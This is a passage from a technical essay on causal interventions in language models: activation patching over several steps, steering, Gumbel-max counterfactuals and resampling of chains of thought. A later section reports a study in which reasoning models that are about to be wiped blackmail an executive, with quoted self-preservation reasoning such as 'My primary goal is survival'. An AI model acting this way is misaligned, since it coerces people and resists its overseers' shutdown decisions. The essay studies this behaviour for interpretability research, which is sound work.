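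Abdullah X next sorted the activations into four groups by similarity and used the true labels to match each group to a hidden state. He then kept the groups fixed and counted how often each one followed another in new sequences. The scores below measure how far these counts were from the true transition probabilities (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match).

| Source of the groups | Easy | Medium | Hard |
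|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy condition, the trained transformer does well, but one with random weights does almost as well (first two rows), so the result is not evidence that training produced these states. Training makes a difference in the medium condition. In the hard condition, the recovered transitions are no better than random.

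Interventions gave similar results. Abdullah X replaced an activation with the average for one group and measured the distance between the output and the symbol probabilities for the matching hidden state. In the easy condition, the right group's average reduced this distance from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong group's average raised it to 0.938. In the hard condition, the right and wrong averages gave almost the same distance (0.0223 and 0.0228).

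Four labels are probably too coarse a state for this task. Even the best possible predictor can identify the current hidden state only 56% of the time in the easy condition and 38% in the hard one, so to predict well it has to keep a probability for each of the four states. Two activations in the same group can represent different probabilities and therefore lead to different next groups, the same problem as with the "not warm" label. Consistent with this, the group from two steps back slightly improved predictions of the next group in the easy and medium conditions. It would not have done so if the current group were a complete state.

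The benchmark tests transitions over whole sequences, but it measures an intervention's effect only on the output at the same position, not on later steps. The hidden process generates every symbol, so there is no closed loop. The benchmark can show that a proposed state is inadequate, but a good score would not show that the state predicts what happens when a model reads its own output.

### Whether a flexible map can fit anything

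The untrained transformers raise a more general worry about alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of essentially any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed
- no layer loses information about the input
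- every layer has some activation that produces each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the proof works because each activation still identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can recover from it the value that any chosen algorithm would have computed for that input.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which could not complete a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, these models still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

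Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. In their view, even a contrived map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a way to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations, which contrived maps usually fail to do. This seems right, and it suggests that a loop might help expose contrived maps, since each further step tests another of the map's predictions.

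A longer run does not rule out trivial abstractions if the map can change from step to step, because one can label the system's first state with the algorithm's first state, the second with its second, and so on. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the triviality problem back to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under loose enough rules almost any physical system implements any computation.

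When the state includes the transcript, using the same map at every step is still not enough to show that the network uses the abstract variable. Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent tracks whether its transcript contains an even number of commas. If τ counts the commas in the transcript and G updates the answer when new text arrives, the transition equation holds at every step for any agent, even one whose network has random weights. It holds because τ computes the answer from the text, so the network need not use the number of commas for anything.

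Interventions over several steps are a stronger test. For example, the hypothesis might also predict that the agent will stop once the number is even. A patch meant to change "odd" to "even" leaves every comma in place, so the agent can recount them at the next step and undo the change. For the theorem to extend to this case, any desired continuation, not just any desired next output, would have to be one that some activation at the patched location can produce. The swaps by Grant and colleagues had almost no effect on the rest of the sequence, which suggests that a single location often can't do this. The doubtful assumption is therefore the one about which outputs an activation can produce, since the unrolled loop still satisfies the assumption of acyclicity.

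Multi-step interventions still don't identify a single algorithm. Grant and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if every later response token and the end token were correct. Under this rule, two different programs scored above 95% in one type of recurrent network when the maps were restricted to invertible linear functions. One program keeps a single count that goes up and then down, and the other keeps separate counts for the two phases. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can convert one into the other. A third program reached only 72% and 89% on two versions of the task. The test could therefore rule out some programs but could not distinguish closely related ones.

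Méloux and colleagues also conclude that their metric makes contrived maps harder to build but does not exclude them. A stricter test for agents would be to fit one simple map on the early steps of some runs, then patch later steps in runs with new content and compare everything that follows with the high-level model's predictions. Repeating this on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score comes from the map and the text alone.

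## What an intervention means when generation continues

In a single forward pass, "replace this activation" fully specifies the intervention, because the pass computes the activation once and no later step responds to the output. In a loop, the researcher also has to decide whether to repeat the replacement at later steps, and whether to let the later text and observations change in response. Depending on these choices, the same patch to the same agent can have a lasting effect, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Random sampling can also make two runs differ even when the patch does nothing.

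### How long an intervention lasts

In an unrolled loop, a one-off intervention replaces a mechanism at a single step, after which the original mechanisms resume. A sustained intervention replaces it at that step and at every remaining one. If F is the normal step and F* the altered one, three steps from the state s₀ lead to:

- F(F(F*(s₀))) with a one-off intervention at the start
- F*(F*(F*(s₀))) with a sustained intervention

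Activation patching sets a variable to a constant, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. Steering adds a vector to whatever a layer computes, so the new mechanism still contains the old one. Their theory covers steering through a broader class of interventions that edit mechanisms instead of discarding them. Both patching and steering can be applied once or sustained as generation continues.

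The thermostat agent shows how much the duration matters. With its goal g of 20 degrees, its action 0.5(g − o) is −1 in a room at 22 degrees. This exactly cancels the sun's 1 degree per step, so the room stays at 22. Now a researcher finds where the agent represents its goal and raises it from 20 to 24. The action becomes +1, which is 2 higher than before. (A one-off change requires a separate copy of the goal for each step, instead of the single goal variable in the earlier graph.)

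| Step | Reading, one-off | Action, one-off | Reading, sustained | Action, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | +1 | 22 | +1 |
| 1 | 24 | −2 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | −1.5 | 25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | −1.25 | 25.5 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 22.25 | −1.125 | 25.75 | −0.875 |
| long run | 22 | −1 | 26 | −1 |

After the one-off patch, the reading is 2 degrees too high, then 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because the agent has its old goal back and cools the room. Under the sustained patch, the reading climbs towards 26 and the action returns to −1, because keeping the temperature stable requires removing the 1 degree per step that the sun adds, whatever the goal is. A researcher who looked only at late actions would find no difference between an agent with a goal of 20 and one with a goal of 24, although the second agent's room is 4 degrees warmer.

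This agent is linear, so the sustained effect is the sum of the one-off effects. The reading rises by 2, then by 2 + 1, then by 2 + 1 + 0.5. One-off effects may not add up this way in language models, which are not linear, so a researcher has to run a sustained patch to learn its effect.

After a one-off patch, a language model can still attend to the original goal in its prompt, but the patch can affect later tokens through both the text the model writes and its stored activations. Most software stores activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and attention at later tokens draws on them, including any that the patch altered. If the scaffold discards these activations and sends the text to the model afresh before the next action, only the text carries the effect forward. The same one-off patch can therefore produce different results in two experiments if only one of them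 keeps the stored activations.

### Whether the later text responds

A held-fixed effect is the effect of an intervention when the later text and observations stay as they were in the original run. A run-forward effect is its effect when the system regenerates everything after the intervention. Holding an observation fixed is itself an intervention, because it replaces the mechanism that would have produced a new one.

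If the readings of the thermostat agent stay at 22, the agent with the patched goal chooses +1 at every step, so its action stays raised by 2 for as long as the patch lasts. The two distinctions combine to give four answers to the question of how the patch changes the action:

| Change in action at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Readings held at 22 | Readings run forward |
|---|---|---|
| One-off patch | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −0.5, −0.25 |
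| Sustained patch | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

At step 1, raising the goal changes the action by 0, −1, 2 or 1, and all four numbers are correct. The held-fixed numbers measure how the agent responds to a given reading, so they are better for studying its internal mechanism. The run-forward numbers show what would happen in the room.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both direct and total effects on generated text. They had Llama 3 8B write records of fictional people in which sex always came before occupation, and occupation before income. They then changed the person's sex in 114 records and looked at the income. For the direct effect, they kept all the other attributes that came before income. For the total effect, they let the model regenerate everything after sex. Either way, most men's incomes stayed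 the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The changes varied more in the regenerated records, where changing the sex could also alter the occupation. The original records would not have shown these effects, since men and women had the same median income.

The longer the fixed stretch, the less a held-fixed effect shows about how the patched model would behave if nothing were held fixed. With the readings held at 22, the patched thermostat agent heats the room at every step, but the room never gets warmer. Likewise, a patched language model may have to continue text it would never have written, so the text is no longer on-policy.

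### Recovery while steering continues

The thermostat agent counteracts a sustained patch because it reads the changed temperature. A language model can do something similar by reading its own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, and steered the answers towards unrelated topics. The researchers took a direction for each topic from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features people can often interpret. They added this direction at one layer for every token the model generated, so the intervention was sustained and its effects were run-forward.

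In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still showed some effect of the steering, in a stray reference to Snell's law, which is about optics.

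Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all answers it recovered, meaning that its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers, so steering caused the restarts. The effect doesn't depend on using directions from an autoencoder. When McKenzie and colleagues used directions from random Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers.

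McKenzie and colleagues then separated the effect of the steering from the effect of the text. They gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2–3% of answers to the same prompts, and about half of those restarts helped. The comparison is rough because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early. Still, off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, without any mechanism that detects the steering.

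A different control tested why the model stays on topic after a restart, with the steering still on. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no earlier text | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an unsteered on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| What the model actually wrote after its restart | 54.5 |

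Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues do not establish whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from internal resistance to the steering. Selection may also contribute, because they define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. The highest score therefore comes from texts that had already succeeded, while the middle score comes from fresh attempts.

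The paper also identifies 26 autoencoder features that might contribute to recovery, because their activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that did not. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. The 26 features seem to contribute, but most recoveries happen without them. On 20 new prompts the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers per condition, that is a difference of only three recoveries (12 against 9). The paper reports a 30–45% reduction on new prompts, which fits the results for two subsets of the features tested separately but not for all 26 together.

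The 3.8% includes only explicit restarts. The judge did not count a model as recovering if it drifted back to the question without comment, so steering may also have been disturbed in some of the other 96.2% of answers. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A person gave an average score of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had rated 8 or more. Nobody knows how common silent recovery is, and the small models may do it too.

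The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. McKenzie and colleagues tuned the steering so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, and they steered at layer 33 partly because it produced clearer recoveries. Much stronger steering made the text too incoherent to recover. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. Still, the experiment shows that the start of an answer can be a poor guide to how a sustained intervention affects the whole answer. This matters for developers who might use steering to make a model more honest, although McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether models recover from that kind of steering.

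### Two questions about a random continuation

Because generation usually involves random draws, "what happens if I patch this activation?" can be a question about an intervention or a counterfactual question. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which places counterfactual questions a level above questions about interventions.

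An interventional question is about proportions, such as how often a patched agent deletes a file. To answer it, a researcher runs the patched agent many times with fresh random draws and compares the results with many unpatched runs. A counterfactual question is about one particular run, such as whether an agent that deleted a file would still have done so with the patch in place. To answer it, the researcher must reuse the random draws from the original run and change only the patched mechanism.

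The model's probabilities alone don't determine which token a run would have produced under a patch. Suppose that tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that a patch changes these to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. A common kind of sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random point. Say the original run produced B. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, the point was between 0.4 and 0.7. After the patch, B covers 0.1 to 0.55 and C covers 0.55 to 1, so the same point would give C half the time. If the order is A, C, B, the point was above 0.7. B covers 0.55 to 1 after the patch, so the same point would always give B.

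Any given token has the same probability under both samplers, before and after the patch, so no number of patched runs could distinguish them. But they give different answers about what would have happened in this run. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. A researcher who asks a counterfactual question therefore has to choose a sampler, or at least know which one the software used.

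### The Gumbel-max construction

The usual choice comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues independently applied it to language models. The sampler draws a separate noise value g_v for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability p_v, and picks the token with the highest total:

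y = argmax_v (log p_v + g_v)

If the noise values are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, each token v is chosen with probability exactly p_v. For the counterfactual, the researcher keeps the same noise values and changes only the probabilities.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.4, and an intervention changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. With noise values of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the totals are:

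| Token | Noise | Total before (0.6 and 0.4) | Total after (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.42 | −0.70 |

A wins both times. It wins whenever B's noise exceeds A's by less than log(p_A/p_B), which is 0.41 before the intervention and 0.85 after it, so any noise that produced A before the intervention will produce A again.

Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. If the original run produced token i, the counterfactual can switch to token j only if j's probability has grown by a larger factor than i's. The proof takes two lines. Write p for the old probabilities and p′ for the new ones. Token i won originally and j wins now, so:

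log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j
log p′_j + g_j > log p′_i + g_i

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′_j/p_j > p′_i/p_i. In the three-token example, B and C both grew by a factor of 1.5, so a run that produced B could not switch to C. The sampler with the order A, B, C lacks this property. Samplers that consider only the most likely tokens, which many systems use, can also lack it, because the original token may drop out of the permitted set.

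Stability makes runs that share noise more alike than independent runs. The runs before and after the intervention produce different tokens 46% of the time with fresh noise, but only 10% of the time with shared noise. In that 10%, the original run produced B and the new one produces A. Chatzi and colleagues found the same tendency when they changed one token in each of 4,000 answers by Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise.

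Counterfactual frequencies therefore differ from interventional ones. If the original run produced B, the counterfactual run also produces B with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, although B's new probability is only 30%. This affects how to read an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-2 XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They collected 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris and generated the counterfactual for each. Rome appeared as the location in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and Paris in the other 45.4%. The researchers had selected sentences whose noise led to "Paris" and then reused that noise, so the edited model would probably write "Paris" less often with fresh noise.

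Researchers can obtain the sampling noise in two ways. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which works only for text they generate themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and draw noise values at random from those that would have produced it. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so one text has many possible counterfactuals.

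### The same token with a different meaning

Stability favours the original token, which is sensible only if the token still means the same thing in the counterfactual. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that for agents it often doesn't. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely again, so the agent's choice to hide from the bear makes it seem more likely to face the lion.

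Pona and colleagues propose keeping the meaning of the action fixed instead. They sort actions into categories, such as cautious and courageous, infer the noise at the category level, and then choose an action that fits. In the lion scene, this favours running away or hiding. They compared the two methods on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, using steering to shift the text from men to women. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases when they reused token noise and in 4% when they used professions as categories.

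The objection is good, but the 4% is weaker evidence for the alternative than it looks. A method that conditions on the profession will tend to preserve it, so the choice of category determines the answer. A researcher who wants to know whether steering towards women also changes people's jobs should not use professions as the category. Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, reproduce the interventional distribution, so more patched runs could not show that their way of pairing runs is the right one. Chatzi and colleagues report that Haugh and Singal raise a similar doubt about stability itself, arguing that whether it is appropriate depends on the application.

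Shared noise can even hide the effect that an experiment is meant to measure. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) used noise inferred from students' essays to write new versions meant to stay close to the original but deserve a different grade. With a Llama model fine-tuned on student writing, reusing the noise raised similarity to the original from 0.38 to 0.80, but agreement with the requested grade fell from an already low 0.15 to about zero. Further training on examples of better and worse matches to each grade restored the agreement but greatly reduced the similarity. The researchers call the Gumbel-max model a modelling choice, not a discovery about how people write.

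### When the two texts diverge

Even with a suitable sampler, sharing noise makes sense only while the two runs face the same decisions. The methods for language models match noise by token position. Suppose the original text is "The shop opens at nine" and a patch makes the model write "usually" after "shop". The original noise at the fourth position favours "at", but the next word should now be "opens". The noise at every later position is also off by one word.

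In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island, and they changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue from there. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched the original word for word up to "After a lifetime of searching", where the original continued with "Lyra" and the new one with "she". Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve finds her lost love. Chatzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's sensitivity to small changes. Misaligned noise may also have contributed, because if the name takes two tokens where "she" takes one, all the later noise would shift relative to the text.

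*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyses the same problem in epidemic simulations. Modellers often run a simulation with and without a vaccine from the same random seed, so that both runs use the same list of random numbers. But a program takes the next number on the list whenever it needs one. Suppose the vaccine is a placebo and the program draws one extra number per recipient to check whether it works. The check always fails, but every later event now receives a different number, so the two epidemics diverge even though the vaccine does nothing.

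Their remedy is to tie each random number to an event, such as "person i infects person j on day t", instead of to its place on a list. An event that occurs in both runs then gets the same number in each. Some events occur in only one run and can't be matched, such as the birth of a child whose parent survived only because of the vaccine.

Text has no obvious list of events. An agent's scaffold could partly make up for this by tying the noise to the step and the token's position within it. A longer thought at step 3 would then leave the noise at step 4 unchanged. But if the patch makes the agent open a different file at step 3, the two runs face different decisions at step 4, and no numbering can make them the same event. The environment's randomness also has to be tied to events, but a researcher usually can't control it on a live website.

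Shared noise is still useful for estimating an intervention's average effect, which requires no claim about what a particular run would have done. In the two-token example, the intervention raises the probability of A by 0.1. A researcher could estimate this by generating many pairs of tokens, one with the intervention and one without, and averaging the differences. With fresh noise, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.24 + 0.21, or 0.45. With shared noise it is 0.09, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision. The average is correct either way, even if the shared noise no longer matches the right events. But the reduction in variance shrinks as the texts diverge, and over a long trajectory the researcher may need nearly as many runs as with fresh noise.

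## Intervening on chains of thought

A model that reasons in writing carries information forward in both its activations and its text, and a researcher can intervene on either. Patching an activation can show where in the network the information is. Replacing a sentence shows how much the rest of the reasoning depends on what the model wrote, but not how the network uses it. Replacing sentences doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it doesn't work for models that reason in hidden states instead of text.

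### Patching reasoning into a direct answer

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 32 short maths problems from a collection called SVAMP. In the clean run, the prompt contains a worked example, so the model writes out its reasoning before "The answer is". In the corrupted run, the example gives only an answer, so the model answers at once. The patching has three stages:

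1. The researchers take one attention head's output at one token of the written reasoning and copy it into the corrupted run, at the position right after "The answer is". They repeat this for every head and every token.
2. They group the tokens by part of speech and find the three heads that work best for each group.
3. They patch all the chosen heads together, typically about a dozen.

The third stage is necessary because no single head had a meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues score the patched run's next-token probabilities with two measures. The first is their divergence from the clean run's probabilities, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 0.69. The second is what share of the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer the patch recovers.

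| Source of the patched activations | Divergence from the clean run | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0 |
| Reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Reasoning about another problem | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random vectors | 0.402 | −0.003 |

Real activations move the output towards the clean run and random vectors do not, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing some heads. But the control is weaker than it looks because, for each head, the search over real activations can choose among several parts of speech, while the control has only one random vector. The researchers also choose the heads using the same problem and score that they report, so a wider search improves the result by itself.

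Activations from ordinary text, such as a restatement of the question, would also be a more informative comparison than random vectors, because they would show whether the source has to be reasoning at all. Activations from reasoning about another problem achieved 88% of the reduction in divergence and 54% of the recovered lead, so a large part of what the patch transfers is not specific to the problem.

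Dura and colleagues also disabled the chosen heads by setting their outputs to zero at every token while the model reasoned. The model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none without the heads chosen by the search over real activations, 4 without those chosen by the random-vector control, and 12 without heads picked blindly. They explain that disabling the control heads has such a large effect because the control tends to find heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. That is plausible, but the main search may favour such heads too. On bare sums such as "14 + 312 =", the model got 2 of 32 right with one set of control heads disabled and 3 with the main set disabled. The heads matter for producing answers, but there is little evidence that they are specific to reasoning.

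In these experiments, the model writes new text only when heads are disabled. For the patch, the researchers change one position and read the next token, so they measure its effect within a single forward pass. This cannot show whether an activation in the middle of an argument changes the next step. The patch also pairs positions with different roles, since it puts a head's output at a word like "friends" where the answer belongs.

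### Patching features before the reasoning starts

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) patched features from sparse autoencoders instead of whole attention heads. They gave school maths problems to two older language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They split the layer 2 activation at the prompt's last token into features, copied some of these from the run with examples into the run without, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

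In the larger model, copying two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3 in one setting, at least a twentyfold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the same kind of patch usually made the correct answer less likely. Randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features.

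This result could have less interesting explanations. The study drew the random features from the whole dictionary, and most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so many of these swaps should change almost nothing. Part of the gain may come from replacing the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it. Passing the activation through the autoencoder without swapping any features would test this. The study also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so the feature numbers in one don't correspond to those in the other. If the swap combined features from both, feature 17 from one run could have overwritten an unrelated feature 17 in the other.

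In this study, "chain of thought" refers to the worked examples. The patch comes before the model writes anything, and the model writes no new reasoning afterward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not trace effects through the reasoning process. Neither study therefore measures the run-forward effect of patching an activation during written reasoning.

### Resampling from a sentence

Replacing sentences makes run-forward effects much easier to measure, because the researcher only has to cut the text at some point and let the model continue. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

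An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This gives too little credit to early steps. Suppose a plan in sentence 10 leads to the right answer only through a calculation in sentence 80. Forced answers will be wrong at every point before sentence 80, so the plan seems useless and the calculation decisive. Bogdan and colleagues instead measure the importance of sentence Sᵢ as follows:

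1. Keep the text before Sᵢ and have the model write a new sentence Tᵢ and everything after it, 100 times. Each continuation is called a rollout.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well and generate 100 rollouts from there.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below the median for the dataset.
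4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

In symbols, with A′ for the answers in the first set and A for those in the second:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% of the time without it, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The importance is never negative, so a sentence that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps it.

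Calculations looked most important when measured with forced answers, but resampling gave the most importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including decisions to go back and reconsider. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a plan to count four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20 (the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three). Once a model has settled on such a plan, it will probably multiply five by four even if a researcher deletes the sentence containing that calculation.

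Resampling measures total effects, so it can't show whether a sentence affects a later step directly or through the sentences in between. To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This gives a held-fixed effect of intervening on the network's internals. The results agreed only loosely with resampling (average rank correlation 0.20), but more closely for sentences fewer than five apart (0.34), which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects, but blocking attention may also push the network into states it would not normally enter.

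The method takes a lot of compute. With 100 rollouts for each of 144 sentences, analyzing one chain takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if they are as long as the original text.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A reasoning model can return to an idea that a researcher has deleted, much as steered models sometimes return to the question they were asked. If the idea reappears two lines later, resampling makes the deleted sentence look unimportant even when the answer depends on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a study of why models resort to blackmail.

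In the scenario, adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They first used the importance formula from *Thought Anchors*, which gave all kinds of sentences roughly the same score.

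They then measured resilience, the number of times an idea returns after being removed. The procedure regenerates the text from the target sentence onwards and finds the new sentence most similar to the target. If the similarity is above a threshold, the count goes up by one and the procedure repeats from that sentence. Otherwise it stops. Suppose a researcher removes "I must prevent the wipe" at sentence 10. The idea returns at sentence 14, then at sentence 22 after a second removal, and not at all after a third. Its resilience is 2.

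The second new measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, counts only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Tⱼ is the sentence at position j in the new text. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, about 1 to 4 rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, if an outcome has two possibilities, changing the probability of one from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect.

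The weak effect is more notable because the self-preservation category could include some plans as well as bare statements of motive. The model that labelled the sentences had instructions to put plans that emphasized survival in that category.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are after-the-fact rationalizations that do not drive the blackmail. They also call this a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether the models are trying to preserve themselves, because the measures cover only text. The prompt is another reason for caution, since deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves in place the emails announcing the wipe, which the model can read again at every token. A model that did act to save itself might not need to write the motive down. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sentences have little effect in this scenario, but much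 weaker evidence about the motive.

### Intervening or selecting

The original importance formula still describes an intervention, even though it discards some rollouts. The text a model writes after sentence i depends only on the text so far and on fresh random draws. A continuation therefore has the same probability whether the model sampled sentence i or a researcher typed it in. Discarding the rollouts where Tᵢ resembles Sᵢ amounts to replacing Sᵢ with a random choice from the model's own alternatives.

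Importance++ is different because its condition depends on everything that happens after the change. Rollouts in which the idea never returns may differ from the others in other ways that also affect the outcome.

For example, suppose that after sentence i the reasoning turns hostile in half the runs and stays calm in the other half. Hostile runs end in blackmail 90% of the time and mention survival 80% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% for calm runs. Within each group, mentioning survival makes no difference to whether a run ends in blackmail.

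| | Share of all runs | Share that never mention survival | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Calm | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 50% in all runs, 26% in those that never mention survival |

The blackmail rate is 50% across all runs but 26% among those that never mention survival, because four-fifths of those runs are calm. If the rate with the original sentence is also 50%, importance++ is about 0.12, even though the idea of survival has no effect on the blackmail rate.

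Researchers can avoid this bias by resampling sentences instead of discarding runs. Whenever the model writes a sentence that expresses the idea, they keep the text before it and resample that sentence until it no longer expresses the idea. This is a sustained intervention because it changes how the model produces every later sentence. In the example, hostile runs would stay hostile, half of all runs would still end in blackmail, and the estimated effect would be zero.

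The study by Macar and colleagues falls between the two. Their formula is a conditional probability, which describes selection, but they obtain the runs with the resilience procedure, which keeps the text up to the point where the idea returned and regenerates from there. This is close to redrawing, except that the procedure regenerates from the closest match and not the first one, so an earlier, weaker mention can survive. Filtering out the runs where that happens, or where the idea is still present after the maximum number of rounds, adds selection.

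The bias in the example exaggerates importance, so it would not explain why self-preservation scored close to zero. It is a bigger problem for the high score of planning sentences. If the model never writes anything like "I will threaten to expose the affair" during a run, it very likely chose a different course, for whatever reason, and selecting those runs could account for some of the high score.

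Selection can also hide an effect, because it favours short runs. If each sentence has a 2% chance of bringing the idea back, the chance that the idea doesn't return is 67% over 20 more sentences but only 13% over 100. If the short runs were the ones that went straight to blackmail, selecting them would raise the blackmail rate and could cancel out a real effect of removing the idea. Reporting the results of redrawing and selection side by side, with the lengths of the runs, would show how large these biases are.

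### Sentences the model would write itself

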